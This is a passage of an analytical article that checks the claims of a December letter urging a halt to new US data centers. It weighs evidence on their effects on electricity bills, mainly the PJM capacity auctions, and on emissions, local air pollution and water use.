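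Researchers at Georgia Tech tried to measure the effect more directly by examining how electricity rates changed in a subset of US counties after the first data center arrived. Their working paper reports a small average increase. Comparing each county with its own past avoids part of the problem of developers choosing cheap locations. But utilities usually set rates across many counties, so a county's first data center may have little to do with its rate. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a sponsored report from an energy consultancy, argues that the question needs more research before anyone can give a firm estimate. The sponsorship is a reason for caution about the report's broader conclusions, but it is probably right about this one.

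Higher utility profits explain at most a modest share of the increase in electricity prices. Fortune (2026) cites an analysis by the Energy & Policy Institute, a watchdog group, showing that profits at 110 publicly listed utility companies rose from $38.8 billion in 2021 to $52.5 billion in 2024. Spread over the roughly 4,000 TWh of electricity sold in the country each year, the extra $13.7 billion comes to about a third of a cent per kWh. The average price for all customers rose by 1.84 cents over those years. The share due to profits may be even smaller because some of these companies also sell gas.

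### The PJM capacity auctions

The clearest evidence that data centers raise bills comes from PJM, the country's largest grid operator. It serves about 65 million people from Washington, DC, to Chicago, and its territory includes the world's largest cluster of data centers, in northern Virginia.

PJM holds auctions to make sure enough power plants will be available in a future year. It forecasts the highest demand, adds a safety margin, and asks plant owners how much they would need to be paid to be ready. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough capacity. The last offer it accepts normally sets the price paid to every plant. When supplies are tight, a fairly small increase in demand can therefore raise the cost of the entire purchase.

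In PJM's July 2024 capacity auction, which covered June 2025 through May 2026, the price of having 1 MW available for one day jumped from about $29 to $270 across most of the region. PJM normally holds these auctions about three years ahead, but it had delayed this one until less than a year before the capacity was due, so nobody had time to build a new power plant in response.

PJM's independent market monitor, which checks whether its auctions are competitive, estimated what the auction would have cost without data center demand. The actual cost was $9.3 billion higher, according to More Perfect Union's *How Data Centers Are Driving Up Your Electricity Costs*. Common Dreams cites a Century Foundation report that puts data centers' share of PJM's capacity costs at 63 percent. Together, the two figures imply a total of a little under $15 billion. E3 compared this auction with the previous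 one and attributed part of the price jump to growing demand, primarily from data centers.

The monitor later estimated the cost of capacity for data centers at $16.6 billion over two auctions, covering the period to 2027, according to Common Dreams. The second auction therefore added about $7.3 billion.

These figures estimate how much less customers would have paid without the data centers. Data centers were not the only cause, because old power plants were also closing and new ones were waiting years to connect to the grid. With more supply, the same data centers would have had a much smaller effect on the price. PJM also buys capacity for the demand it forecasts, so customers can pay for capacity meant for data centers that open late or never open. Even so, the estimate is better evidence of cause than a comparison of state averages, because it isolates the effect of data center demand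 on one price.

### Turning $9.3 billion into a monthly bill

Households do not bear the entire $16.6 billion cost, because offices, factories and the data centers themselves also pay for capacity. But news reports often divide the full amount by the number of people in the region. Common Dreams gets about $255 per person this way, which would be more than $1,000 over two years for a family of four.

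A better estimate divides the $9.3 billion by the roughly 800 TWh of electricity that customers in PJM's region use each year, which gives about 1.2 cents per kWh. The average US household uses 880 kWh a month, so its share is a little over $10 a month, or around $120 a year. The actual amount could be higher, because utilities usually divide capacity costs according to demand at peak times, and homes use a lot of power on hot summer afternoons.

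The amount also depends on where a household lives. In states such as New Jersey and Maryland, utilities buy most of their customers' power on the market, so the higher price reached customers as old supply contracts expired. Rhodium Group reports that new contracts began to include it in June 2025. Virginia's largest utility owns most of the power plants that supply it. Those plants receive capacity payments that help offset the ones the utility makes, so its customers have more protection from the auction price.

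Virginians may instead pay for the plants and lines that the utility builds to serve new data centers. A study cited in Harvard Magazine projected that each customer would pay an extra $150 to $450 a year by 2040, or about $13 to $38 a month, if developers build as planned and the state keeps its current rate structure. That is a long-range forecast, and regulators can still change the rates, but the upper estimate is more than three times the current cost of data centers in the PJM auction example.

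Some widely repeated figures for bill increases are much too high. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in June 2026 that electricity bills near large data centers had risen by as much as 267 percent in five years. PolitiFact found that the figure refers to wholesale power costs, which are only one part of a household's bill. No region's residential bills had risen nearly that much.

### Why the national and regional findings can both hold

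The PJM estimate and the Berkeley Lab study can both be right, because $9.3 billion is small when spread over the whole country. Americans bought 4,051 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy. Spread over all of that electricity, the cost is about 0.23 cents per kWh, less than 2 percent of the average price in 2024. A family in New Jersey could therefore pay an extra $10 a month with little change in the national average price.

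The capacity charge started in June 2025, so only seven months of it fell within the period the Berkeley Lab researchers studied. It had no effect on the signers' figure for 2021 to 2024. If utilities had passed on the whole cost immediately, it would have added about 1 percent to the average US electricity price in 2025. That is a substantial part of the year's 2.6 percent real increase, though utilities that own their plants or had older contracts would have passed on less.

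E3 notes that the Berkeley Lab researchers found PJM to be an exception. Elsewhere, new demand often helped cover the cost of the existing grid, but in PJM it arrived when the region was running short of power plants. The signers were right that data centers can raise electricity prices, but they chose the wrong years and treated a regional problem as a national one.

### Prices in 2026

Residential electricity rates rose a further 7.3 percent between April 2025 and April 2026, according to Consumer Reports. PJM's higher capacity charge took effect during that period, but data centers' share of the charge would explain less than 2 percentage points of the national increase. Most of the increase must have other causes, though these may include data centers' effects on wholesale power prices and grid spending, which the auction estimate leaves out.

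The state figures fit the signers' argument better. EUCI, an energy industry training company, citing EIA data, reports that average prices in February 2026 were higher than a year earlier in 43 states and the District of Columbia. The largest increases were in Virginia, at 26.3 percent, and Ohio, at 21.9 percent. Both states are in PJM and have had data center building booms. They stood out less in September 2025, when residential prices were up 9 percent in Virginia and 12 percent in Ohio from a year earlier.

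Data centers probably account for some of the February increase in both states, but the capacity auction cannot explain all of it. The 1.2 cents per kWh in the household example is about 9 percent of the average US price in 2024, and roughly a third of Virginia's increase. EIA attributed the national rise to higher investment and fuel costs. A single winter month is also a poor guide to a long-term trend, because cold weather can sharply raise fuel and wholesale power prices. The war with Iran has put further pressure on energy prices in 2026, which makes the effect of data centers harder to isolate.

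High prices and fast-rising prices are also different problems. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Maine had the most expensive electricity in the continental United States in February, at around 27 cents per kWh, and none of them is a major site of data center construction. A halt to new data centers would do little about the causes of their high prices.

New data centers are likely to have a larger effect on bills in the next few years. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) lists growing demand, the replacement of old equipment, and protection against extreme weather among the reasons that spending on transmission and distribution will probably stay high through 2030. Rhodium also expects gas prices to depend more on international events as the United States exports more gas. According to a count cited by Food & Water Watch, electric and gas utilities requested $31 billion in rate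 increases in 2025, twice as much as the year before, although regulators often approve less than utilities request.

The Trump administration expects the opposite effect. In July 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called data centers the "greatest tool" for slowing the rise in electricity prices. He could be right about places where utilities have spare capacity and data centers pay their full share, but PJM is not currently one of them. According to Common Dreams, the grid operator had announced another round of large increases the day before Wright spoke, and had named data centers as the "primary driver" of growth.

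## How much electricity would the growth take, and what would it do to the climate?

Data centers could well triple their electricity use in five years. They would then use as much electricity as roughly 50 to 65 million households, about twice the number in the December letter. The signers' other figure, that fossil fuels supply 56 percent of the power, is about right. But it describes the shared grid, while the climate effect of new data centers depends on which power plants run, open or stay open to serve them.

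### Thirty million households

Data centers used 176 TWh in 2023. Tripling that would add 352 TWh a year and bring the total to 528 TWh, enough for about 48 million households at the Congressional Research Service's ratio of 80,000 households per 100 MW. The signers' wording refers to the total, but their figure of 30 million households equals about 329 TWh a year at that ratio, which is much closer to the increase.

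Food & Water Watch's original calculation, in its March 2025 fact sheet *A No Brainer*, was that AI servers could use around 300 TWh in 2028. That figure leaves out ordinary servers, storage and cooling. The group cited a page of the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), the Berkeley Lab report that set the 2023 baseline. The report projects that servers of all kinds will use 240 to 380 TWh in 2028. Ordinary servers used nearly 60 TWh in 2023. If that amount stays about the same, AI servers would use roughly 180 to 320 TWh in 2028, so Food & Water Watch chose a number near the top of the range.

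The fact sheet separately mentioned that demand from all data centers could triple. A month later, Food & Water Watch's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) joined the two statements with "Given that." In November, Food & Water Watch's *No More New Data Centers!* (2025) referred to "artificial intelligence data centers" instead of AI servers, and the December letter referred only to data centers.

The mix-up weakened the signers' case. The 302 TWh that Smith and colleagues project for 2026 would supply about 28 million households even without tripling. In its March 2026 report, Food & Water Watch used 580 TWh, the top of Berkeley Lab's 2028 range for all data centers, and calculated that it would supply more than 55 million households.

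### Forecasts for 2030

Data centers' electricity use could plausibly triple in five years. The central projection by Smith and colleagues for 2030 is 649 TWh, 2.8 times their estimate for 2025. Their full range is 521 to 843 TWh, or 2.2 to 3.6 times the 2025 level. For 2028, their central figure is 464 TWh, near the middle of the 325 to 580 TWh that the lab projected in 2024. EPRI's 2026 forecast for 2030 has a wider range, roughly 390 to 800 TWh. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) gives EPRI's range as 9 to 17 percent of US electricity.

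The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly wealthy governments on energy policy, expects slower growth. In early 2025 it projected that US data centers would use about 430 TWh in 2030. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that worldwide consumption will roughly double, from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. The agency's November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* puts the 2030 figure at 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

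These global figures are hard to reconcile with Berkeley Lab's, and one of the two forecasts is probably far off. If US data centers' electricity use grew from 234 to 649 TWh, they would account for about four-fifths of the worldwide growth in the November outlook, although they now use only about half of the world total.

Smith and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to assumptions about how many servers and AI chips manufacturers will ship. Firm orders extend only six months to two years ahead, so anyone forecasting 2030 has to guess. Market analysts recently cut their estimates of the AI chips shipped in 2030 by as much as half, yet raised their revenue estimates, because they now expect the chips to be more powerful and more expensive.

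How companies use the chips matters even more. In the central case, the researchers assume that an idle AI server draws 20 percent of its maximum power and that servers answering users' requests work at 20 percent of their capacity. Raising both figures to 30 percent adds 133 TWh in 2030, the largest effect of any single change they tested. If AI chips last four years instead of five, the total falls to 590 TWh. The researchers also count every custom-designed AI chip as if it were in the United States, though Google sells time on some of its own in Taiwan, Hong Kong and the Netherlands, so their central figure is probably somewhat too high.

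More efficient technology may not reduce total electricity use. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the electricity needed for each AI task is falling at a rate unprecedented in energy history, but more people are using AI and some newer uses take far more power. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) projects that AI-focused data centers worldwide will triple their electricity use by 2030, while conventional ones will use 40 percent more.

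Data centers' share of national demand also depends on how much electricity everyone else uses. Smith and colleagues calculate that 649 TWh would be 11.8 percent of US electricity in 2030, using a forecast in which all other demand grows 24 percent in six years, a sharp break with the recent past. IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* projects that total US consumption will rise by close to 2 percent a year. At that pace, the country would use about 4,500 TWh in 2030, and data centers' share would be more than 14 percent.

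### Why many planned data centers never open

Forecasts based on developers' requests for power tend to be higher than forecasts based on equipment. A developer who is still choosing a site may approach several utilities, and each may add the same project to its plans. Shehabi and colleagues count servers partly to avoid this double counting. Developers also request about twice the capacity they use on average, so Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh would require about 148 GW of grid connections. A planner who assumed constant use of all 148 GW would forecast nearly 1,300 TWh.

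Food & Water Watch makes a similar assumption when it warns that data centers in New York are seeking more than 9,000 MW, about 1.5 times as much power as all the state's households use. The comparison holds only if every project opens and runs at full power all year. If they all opened but averaged half power, they would use about three-quarters as much as the households.

Many planned data centers will not open. The IEA's November outlook found that those planned in Texas and northern Virginia far exceed what the grids there can now support, and the agency does not expect all of them to be built, Asianet Newsable reports. Chip packaging, memory and power equipment are also in short supply. The agency had warned earlier that strain on grids could delay as many as a fifth of projects, according to ITPro's *AI will chew through the same amount of energy as Japan*. Investors may also lose patience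 if AI doesn't earn enough. Local opponents had blocked or delayed about $64 billion in projects by March 2025, according to a tally that Food & Water Watch cites.

Berkeley Lab's estimate of 649 TWh does not account for limits on grid power, so it is how much electricity the expected equipment would use if its owners could plug it all in.

### Where the 56 percent comes from

The signers gave no source for the fossil fuel share, but it matches the finding in *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2024). The team, led from Harvard's school of public health, gathered data on 2,132 data centers that operated between September 2023 and August 2024, about 78 percent of the US total. It used a statistical model to estimate missing power ratings for 337 of them. Assuming that all the centers ran at 75 percent of their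 maximum power, it estimated their total electricity use at 193 TWh.

Nobody can trace electricity through the grid from a power plant to a particular building, so the researchers assigned each data center to its balancing authority, the organization that keeps supply and demand equal in one region. They assumed that a plant producing 10 percent of a region's electricity also supplied 10 percent of what each data center there used. They estimated that fossil fuels supplied just over 56 percent of data centers' electricity, with coal alone supplying 16 percent of the total. Nuclear plants and renewables each supplied about a fifth.

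Other estimates are close. Food & Water Watch cites figures of more than 40 percent for gas and 15 percent for coal. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), the Harvard team's follow-up study, covers 403 large sites and puts the fossil fuel share at 54 percent.

The signers' figure is therefore sound, but it doesn't show that data centers rely more on fossil fuels than other electricity users do, because fossil fuels supplied about 60 percent of all US electricity in 2023. The method assigns each data center the same mix of power sources as the region around it, so it could show a large difference only if data centers were concentrated in regions with an unusual mix.

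### How much carbon dioxide data centers cause

The Harvard team's emissions estimate is less reliable than its fuel shares. The 2024 study by Guidi and colleagues attributes 106 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent to data centers, or 2.18 percent of US emissions from energy use. That is 548 grams per kWh, 48 percent above the national average, and the follow-up gives nearly the same figure. Shehabi and colleagues also based their estimate on regional grids but found 61 million tons for 2023, or 340 grams per kWh, slightly below their national average of 350.

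The fuel shares support the lower estimate. Emission factors in Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid imply about 930 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh from a coal plant and 400 from an efficient gas plant. Nuclear and renewable plants emit almost nothing while running. A mix of 16 percent coal, 40 percent gas and 44 percent other sources would therefore emit about 310 grams per kWh.

The Harvard team may have averaged over fossil fuel plants alone. Dividing those 310 grams by the fossil share of 56 percent gives about 550, almost exactly the published figure. The team's number for California's main grid, about 374 grams, is also close to a gas plant's, though the state gets much of its electricity from renewables. Whatever the cause, Berkeley Lab's 61 million tons is the better estimate, equal to about 1.3 percent of US emissions from energy use.

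### What one more data center adds

A moratorium would affect new data centers, so the marginal emission rate, which is how much total emissions rise when demand increases, is more useful here than the average rate, which divides the grid's existing pollution among its existing customers. Wind and solar farms usually sell all the power they can produce, and nuclear reactors already run near full output, so when a data center starts up, grid operators mostly have to call on plants that burn fuel. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid note that gas plants often meet additional US demand, with coal plants contributing less.

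A data center that draws a steady 100 MW would cause about 307,000 tons of carbon dioxide emissions a year at the national average rate for electricity. It would cause about 350,000 tons if all of its power came from gas plants and about 820,000 if it all came from coal. Even in a windy state, a data center can therefore add a lot of emissions if a coal plant increases its output to meet the demand.

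These figures leave out methane, the main component of natural gas, which leaks from wells and pipelines. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid assume that 2.3 percent of the gas escapes. By standard estimates of methane's warming effect, leakage at that rate would add about 70 percent to the climate impact of burning the gas when measured over 20 years. Measured over a century, it would add about a quarter.

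Over several years, the extra power may come from a plant that doesn't exist yet or one that was about to close. In that case, the climate effect depends more on which plants utilities plan to build and retire than on today's mix of power sources.

### New gas plants, old coal plants and clean power deals

Utilities in Georgia, Virginia and the Carolinas plan to open 20 GW of gas plants by 2040, mainly to serve data centers, according to Food & Water Watch. If those plants ran at 60 percent of capacity, they would emit about 42 million tons a year, more than two-thirds of Berkeley Lab's estimate for all US data centers in 2023. In Louisiana, a utility plans its first new gas plants in 50 years to power a Meta data center. Food & Water Watch compiled these examples from news reports to support its campaign, and some of the plants may never be built. Any gas plants that developers build for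 their own sites would add to these emissions.

Coal plants are also staying open longer. Food & Water Watch cites a Reuters finding that owners postponed or canceled 60 percent of the oil, gas and coal plant retirements scheduled in PJM in 2025. Data centers are one reason, because they helped raise the payments plants receive for being available. The Trump administration has also favored keeping coal plants open. A plant kept open only as a reserve may emit little, so the number of delayed retirements is a poor guide to how much pollution they will cause.

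Technology companies have also signed contracts for clean power. Microsoft has agreed to buy electricity from a reactor that had shut down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the energy company NextEra plans to reopen a closed nuclear plant in Iowa as early as 2028 to supply AI data centers. These restarts would add low-carbon power to the grid, whereas a contract with a plant that is already running may change only who gets credit for its electricity.

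Food & Water Watch objects even to data centers that run on new renewable power, because the same wind or solar farm could have replaced a fossil fuel plant. That reasoning is correct if someone would have built the farm anyway, but if the data center's contract paid for it, stopping the data center would also stop the farm.

Companies' own reports don't reliably show how much they have reduced emissions. *A No Brainer* cites a Guardian investigation that found emissions from data centers owned by Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft were more than seven times the official figures between 2020 and 2022. Much of the gap comes from certificates that companies buy for renewable power produced elsewhere. Even the companies' own figures show total emissions rising, by nearly 50 percent at Google from 2019 to 2023 and by around 30 percent at Microsoft from 2020 to 2024, though these totals cover much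 more than data centers.

### Emissions under different choices

In Berkeley Lab's central projection, data centers use 457 TWh more electricity in 2030 than in 2024. The effect on emissions depends heavily on the source of that electricity. The estimates below use the coal and gas emission rates given earlier and leave out methane leaks. One case uses a forecast, cited by Food & Water Watch, that renewables will meet 40 percent of data centers' new demand to 2030.

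| Source of the added 457 TWh | Added carbon dioxide (million metric tons a year) |
|---|---|
| Coal plants | 427 |
| Gas plants | 183 |
| The mix that served data centers in 2023 | 155 |
| 40% renewables, 60% gas plants | 110 |
| New wind, solar or nuclear plants | Close to zero |

The all-gas case would add almost 4 percent to current US emissions from energy use. Across Berkeley Lab's full range of demand, the increase would be 132 to 261 million tons. A mix of renewables and gas seems the most likely of these outcomes, given utilities' and technology companies' plans, but delayed coal closures could push the added emissions well above 110 million tons.

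Emissions would depend partly on where data centers are built, because some regions still rely heavily on coal, including parts of Wyoming, Colorado, Kansas and Missouri. If coal rather than gas plants supplied a fifth of the new demand, emissions would be about 49 million tons a year higher. Developers could reduce emissions by building where new clean power can connect quickly, though those places may lack the fiber lines or customers they want nearby.

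Xiao and colleagues, cited in a 2026 study by Guidi and colleagues, projected that AI servers in the United States could cause lower emissions, between 24 and 44 million tons a year from 2024 to 2030. At the 2023 emissions rate for data centers, using about 130 TWh of electricity would produce 44 million tons. Berkeley Lab expects AI servers to use more than 350 TWh in 2030, so the estimate looks too low unless the grid becomes much cleaner or AI grows more slowly.

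A national pause would avoid some of these emissions, provided that developers did not build the same data centers in other countries.

### Air pollution near data centers

Carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, but other pollutants mainly harm people nearby. Gas turbines and diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and can worsen asthma. On-site turbines bring this pollution closer to homes. The small turbines that developers can install quickly are also often inefficient. A turbine that converts a third of its fuel's energy into electricity emits about 550 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh, compared with 400 for an efficient gas plant.

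The best-known dispute is in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI used gas turbines to power its Colossus data center. In April 2025, Food & Water Watch reported that at least 18 were operating without permits. The group's March 2026 report refers to 35 unpermitted turbines that could emit an estimated 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, with an estimated public health cost of $160 million.

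Food & Water Watch also reports that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site rose by nearly 80 percent. That is a serious concern in a county that already led the state in emergency visits for asthma. But weather and other sources can affect peak readings, so the increase does not show how much pollution came from the turbines. The group says the neighborhood's cancer rate is four times the national average. Cancers usually take years to develop, so the new turbines cannot explain that rate, though they may add to the risks residents face.

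Diesel backup generators are far more common than on-site turbines, and they emit much more nitrogen oxide per unit of electricity. In 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency clarified that data centers may run their generators for up to 50 hours a year to relieve the grid. The factors in Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid imply about 15 kilograms of nitrogen oxide per megawatt-hour for an engine without pollution controls. A site that produced 100 MW with such engines for all 50 hours would emit about 76 metric tons.

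That is a small fraction of the potential emissions in Memphis, and newer engines with pollution controls would emit less. But many data centers are close together in places such as Loudoun County, Virginia, where generators produced black smoke in June 2025. Grid operators are most likely to need the generators all at once on hot summer afternoons, when smog forms most easily.

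## How much water do data centers use?

Data centers nationwide used about 17 billion gallons of water for cooling in 2023, less than 0.04 percent of the water the country consumed. The signers of the December letter overstated how much water a tripling of data centers would require by more than ten times. But a single large site can strain a town's supply, because data centers use the most water on hot summer afternoons and the utility has to meet the site's needs on the hottest day of the year.

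### Evaporation, closed loops and air cooling

Data centers remove heat in two steps. First, air or liquid carries the heat away from the chips without consuming water. Other equipment then releases the heat outdoors, and this step uses most of a data center's water.

In a cooling tower, pumps spray warm water over large surfaces. Some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest. Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a tower that removed all the servers' heat by evaporation would need about 1.5 liters, or 0.4 gallons, for every kilowatt-hour the servers used. Minerals build up in the water left behind, so operators flush it out after a few cycles and add fresh water.

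A dry cooler works more like a car radiator. Fans blow outside air across hot pipes, and no water evaporates. Many newer sites use dry cooling for most of the year and evaporation only in hot weather.

A data center with "closed-loop" cooling may still evaporate water outdoors, because the term usually describes the sealed pipes that carry heat away from the chips. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an Indiana project whose owner advertises a closed loop that recirculates the same water, yet has reserved 8 million gallons a day for the hottest periods.

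Some designs use almost no water. ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from a technology think tank that opposes halting construction, reports that Microsoft has introduced AI data centers that use no water for cooling. Nvidia's latest AI equipment can run on coolant as warm as 113°F, a temperature that dry coolers can maintain even in warm climates.

Cooling with air saves water but usually takes more electricity. Company disclosures cited by Han and colleagues suggest that water-cooled sites use 25 to 35 percent less electricity than air-cooled ones, especially in summer. The difference over a full year can be much smaller. In Nevada, one company's mostly dry-cooled site used 6 to 10 percent more electricity than its evaporatively cooled one for the same computing load.

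Generating that extra electricity also takes water. Power plants use about 1.2 gallons per kilowatt-hour on average across the grid, according to Berkeley Lab, so the Nevada difference would add roughly 0.1 gallon for each kilowatt-hour the servers used. Microsoft's Arizona data centers evaporate 0.43 gallons on site per kilowatt-hour of server use, according to *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023). Dry cooling should therefore save water overall in most places, but it adds to electricity demand on days when the grid is under the most strain.

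Axios' *Arizona emerges as test case for AI's energy and water crunch* (2026) reports that many, and possibly all, data centers in Arizona are switching to cooling methods that use less water. Google's site cools its chips with a closed loop and the building with air-based chillers, even when the temperature reaches 107°F.

### Withdrawal and consumption

Withdrawal is the amount of water a user takes from a river, an aquifer or a utility. Consumption is the part that doesn't go back, usually because it evaporates. Han and colleagues found that data centers consume about three-quarters of what they withdraw, and the Pacific Institute (2026), a water research group, gives nearly the same figure for a typical site. City homes consume only 5 to 15 percent, because most of their water goes down the drain to a treatment plant and then back to a river. A gallon delivered to a data center therefore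 usually leaves less for people downstream than a gallon delivered to a house.

Power plants often withdraw enormous amounts of water and return nearly all of it at a higher temperature. Li and colleagues cite national averages of 11.6 gallons withdrawn and 0.8 gallons consumed per kilowatt-hour. Mixing up the two measures can make data centers' water use seem many times larger. For example, Food & Water Watch says that Google, Meta and Microsoft withdrew 580 billion gallons in 2022 for power and cooling. That is about two and a half times Berkeley Lab's estimate of all the water US data centers consumed in 2023, including at power plants.

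### The claim about 18.5 million households

The signers' figure of 18.5 million households, "simply for cooling the computer servers," comes from Food & Water Watch's fact sheet *A No Brainer*. The group multiplied 300 TWh of electricity for AI servers by 2.4 gallons per kilowatt-hour and got 720 billion gallons. This total excludes water used to generate electricity, which the fact sheet describes as an additional burden.

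Food & Water Watch then divided the total by a household's indoor needs under a standard recommended by California agencies. The result implies about 107 gallons a day per household. The Environmental Protection Agency's usual estimate for an average family is about 300 gallons a day, including lawns and other outdoor uses. At that rate, 720 billion gallons would supply only 6.6 million households. The letter left out the word "indoor," and so did News From The States when it reported the same figure from the group's March 2026 report.

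The cooling rate causes a much larger error. Li and colleagues, whom Food & Water Watch cited, give a range of 1 to 9 liters (0.26 to 2.4 gallons) per kilowatt-hour. The top of the range apparently comes from one large data center in Arizona during the summer. Food & Water Watch applied that rate to every AI server in the country for a full year. The fact sheet said "as much as" 720 billion gallons, but the signers presented the household figure as what a tripling would require.

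Nine liters is hard to explain, even for Arizona. It is about six times as much water as must evaporate to remove the servers' heat, and Microsoft's annual average in the state is 1.6 liters. The summer reading may include water used for something else, or it may be wrong.

EPRI estimates that US data centers used an average of 0.36 liters of water (about 0.1 gallon) per kilowatt-hour in 2023, and expects the average to reach 0.45 to 0.48 liters by 2028. The table applies different rates to the same 300 TWh and keeps Food & Water Watch's definition of a household.

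| Cooling rate | Gallons per kWh | Total (billion gallons a year) | Households, indoor use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food & Water Watch's rate | 2.4 | 720 | 18.5 million |
| All server heat removed by evaporation | 0.4 | 120 | 3 million |
| Average expected for 2028 | 0.12–0.13 | 36–38 | 0.9–1 million |
| Average in 2023 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.8 million |

The International Energy Agency's household comparison leads to a similar result. According to the Congressional Research Service, it implies that a 100 MW data center directly consumes as much water as 2,600 households. At that ratio, it would take about 710 GW of data centers to match 18.5 million households, while the entire US grid delivers about 460 GW on average. The 300 TWh in Food & Water Watch's calculation averages 34 GW over a year, which would match about 890,000 households.

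If direct water use by all data centers, not just AI servers, tripled from its 2023 level, it would reach 52 billion gallons, enough for the indoor needs of about 1.3 million households. Adding the water consumed at power plants would bring the total to 685 billion gallons, enough for 17.6 million households. The letter's number is close to this second estimate, but that is a coincidence, and the signers explicitly limited their claim to cooling.

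In the paper that Food & Water Watch used, Li and colleagues also reported a better projection from Berkeley Lab, which expected all US data centers to consume 150 to 280 billion liters (40 to 74 billion gallons) of water on site in 2028. Food & Water Watch's total for AI servers alone is at least nine times higher.

### National totals

Shehabi and colleagues estimated that data centers' direct water use roughly tripled, from 5.6 billion gallons in 2014 to about 17 billion in 2023. Like the lab's electricity totals, these are modeled figures.

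Company reports suggest that the estimate of 17 billion gallons for 2023 is about right. Han and colleagues compiled 2024 water consumption figures for five of the largest technology companies and seven firms that rent out data center space, filling some gaps with their own estimates. The 12 companies together consumed about 11 billion gallons. The five technology companies account for 86 percent of the computing load at sites of their type, and the seven rental firms account for 22 percent at sites of theirs. If the rest of each group used water at the same rate, the total would be about 21 billion gallons, which is consistent with the 2023 estimate given how fast the industry was growing.

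The companies' water consumption ranged from 0.06 to 1.36 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing. Google's disclosures show that individual sites vary even more. Truthout reports that Google's data center in Council Bluffs, Iowa, used about 1 billion gallons in a year, while its air-cooled one in Pflugerville, Texas, used 10,000 gallons.

Indirect use is larger but harder to estimate. Berkeley Lab put the water consumed to generate data centers' electricity at 211 billion gallons in 2023, 12 times their direct use. Much of that is evaporation from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. ITIF objects to counting this evaporation and calculates an average of 0.47 gallons per kilowatt-hour for plants that make electricity from heat. Applying that rate to all 176 TWh of electricity data centers used gives about 83 billion gallons.

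ITIF's approach is better for judging new data centers. A reservoir evaporates about the same amount whether or not another data center opens, and dams often store water for farms and cities as well. As with carbon dioxide emissions, the effect of new demand depends on which power plants increase output to meet it. A gas plant usually needs water for cooling, while a solar farm needs almost none. ITIF's argument that companies' renewable power contracts reduce the total is weaker when the contracts are with existing solar or wind farms.

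The International Energy Agency's estimate is lower still. In its household comparison, the agency attributes 60 percent of a US data center's water consumption to power plants, while Berkeley Lab's figures imply 92 percent. The figure of 211 billion gallons is an estimate rather than a measurement.

Cooling and electricity also draw on different water supplies. Most power plant water is unfit to drink, and the plant may be far from the data center. Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) describes forthcoming Harvard research by Guidi and Dominici that treats the two uses as separate problems for this reason. A city can limit how much drinking water a data center uses, but it usually has little control over a power plant in another county.

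### Why one federal report says 2 percent

The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (July 2026) puts data centers' direct use at about 2 percent of total US water consumption. It also cites Berkeley Lab's figure of 17 billion gallons, which is inconsistent with that percentage.

The United States consumed about 132 billion gallons of fresh water a day in the early 2010s, according to *Expert Insights* from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump. That is 48 trillion gallons a year. Data centers' direct use of 17 billion gallons equals 0.04 percent of that total, and a 2 percent share would be more than 960 billion gallons. Adding all 211 billion gallons of indirect use would raise data centers' share to only about 0.5 percent.

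The Congressional Research Service's only source for the 2 percent is *Cooling the Cloud*, a 2025 paper from the American Water Works Association, whose members include water utilities. Most likely, the association compared data centers' water consumption with that of utilities' customers, and the agency mistakenly described the customers' total as all US consumption. Farms and power plants, which mostly have their own water supplies, account for much of US consumption.

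The numbers support that explanation. Han and colleagues project that data centers will consume 60 to 110 billion gallons in 2030 if they keep using water at current rates. They calculate that this would be 4 to 7 percent of consumption from public water systems, which implies a total of roughly 1.5 trillion gallons. Data centers' 17 billion gallons would be a little over 1 percent of that total, and growth since 2023 could have brought the share close to 2 percent.

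### Where the water runs short

Utilities can't easily share water across the country because moving it long distances is expensive. Most data centers buy treated water from a local system, which must have enough pipes, pumps and treatment capacity to meet demand on its busiest day.

Han and colleagues estimate that a data center's highest daily water use is typically 3 to 10 times its average, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 times for other customers as a group. The gap between peak and average use can be widest at sites that rarely evaporate water for cooling. One planned AI data center in Wisconsin would average about 23,000 gallons a day, but its plans call for up to 700,000 to be available. The utility would have to be ready to supply about 30 times the average, even though the annual total would look harmless.

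A data center with 100 MW of computing equipment and evaporative cooling generally needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons of water on its busiest day. In a 2006 federal survey, water systems serving between 10,000 and 50,000 people had an average of 840,000 gallons a day to spare. The survey is old, but building new capacity is slow, and finding a new water source can take 20 years.

The Congressional Research Service reports that Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, accounted for nearly 30 percent of the city's water consumption after tripling their use in five years. Food & Water Watch notes that the area is dry and usually off limits to new industrial water users. The city wants to expand its reservoir, but the reservoir is on federal land, so the expansion would require an environmental review and federal approval. City officials have considered asking for legislation to transfer the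 land instead.

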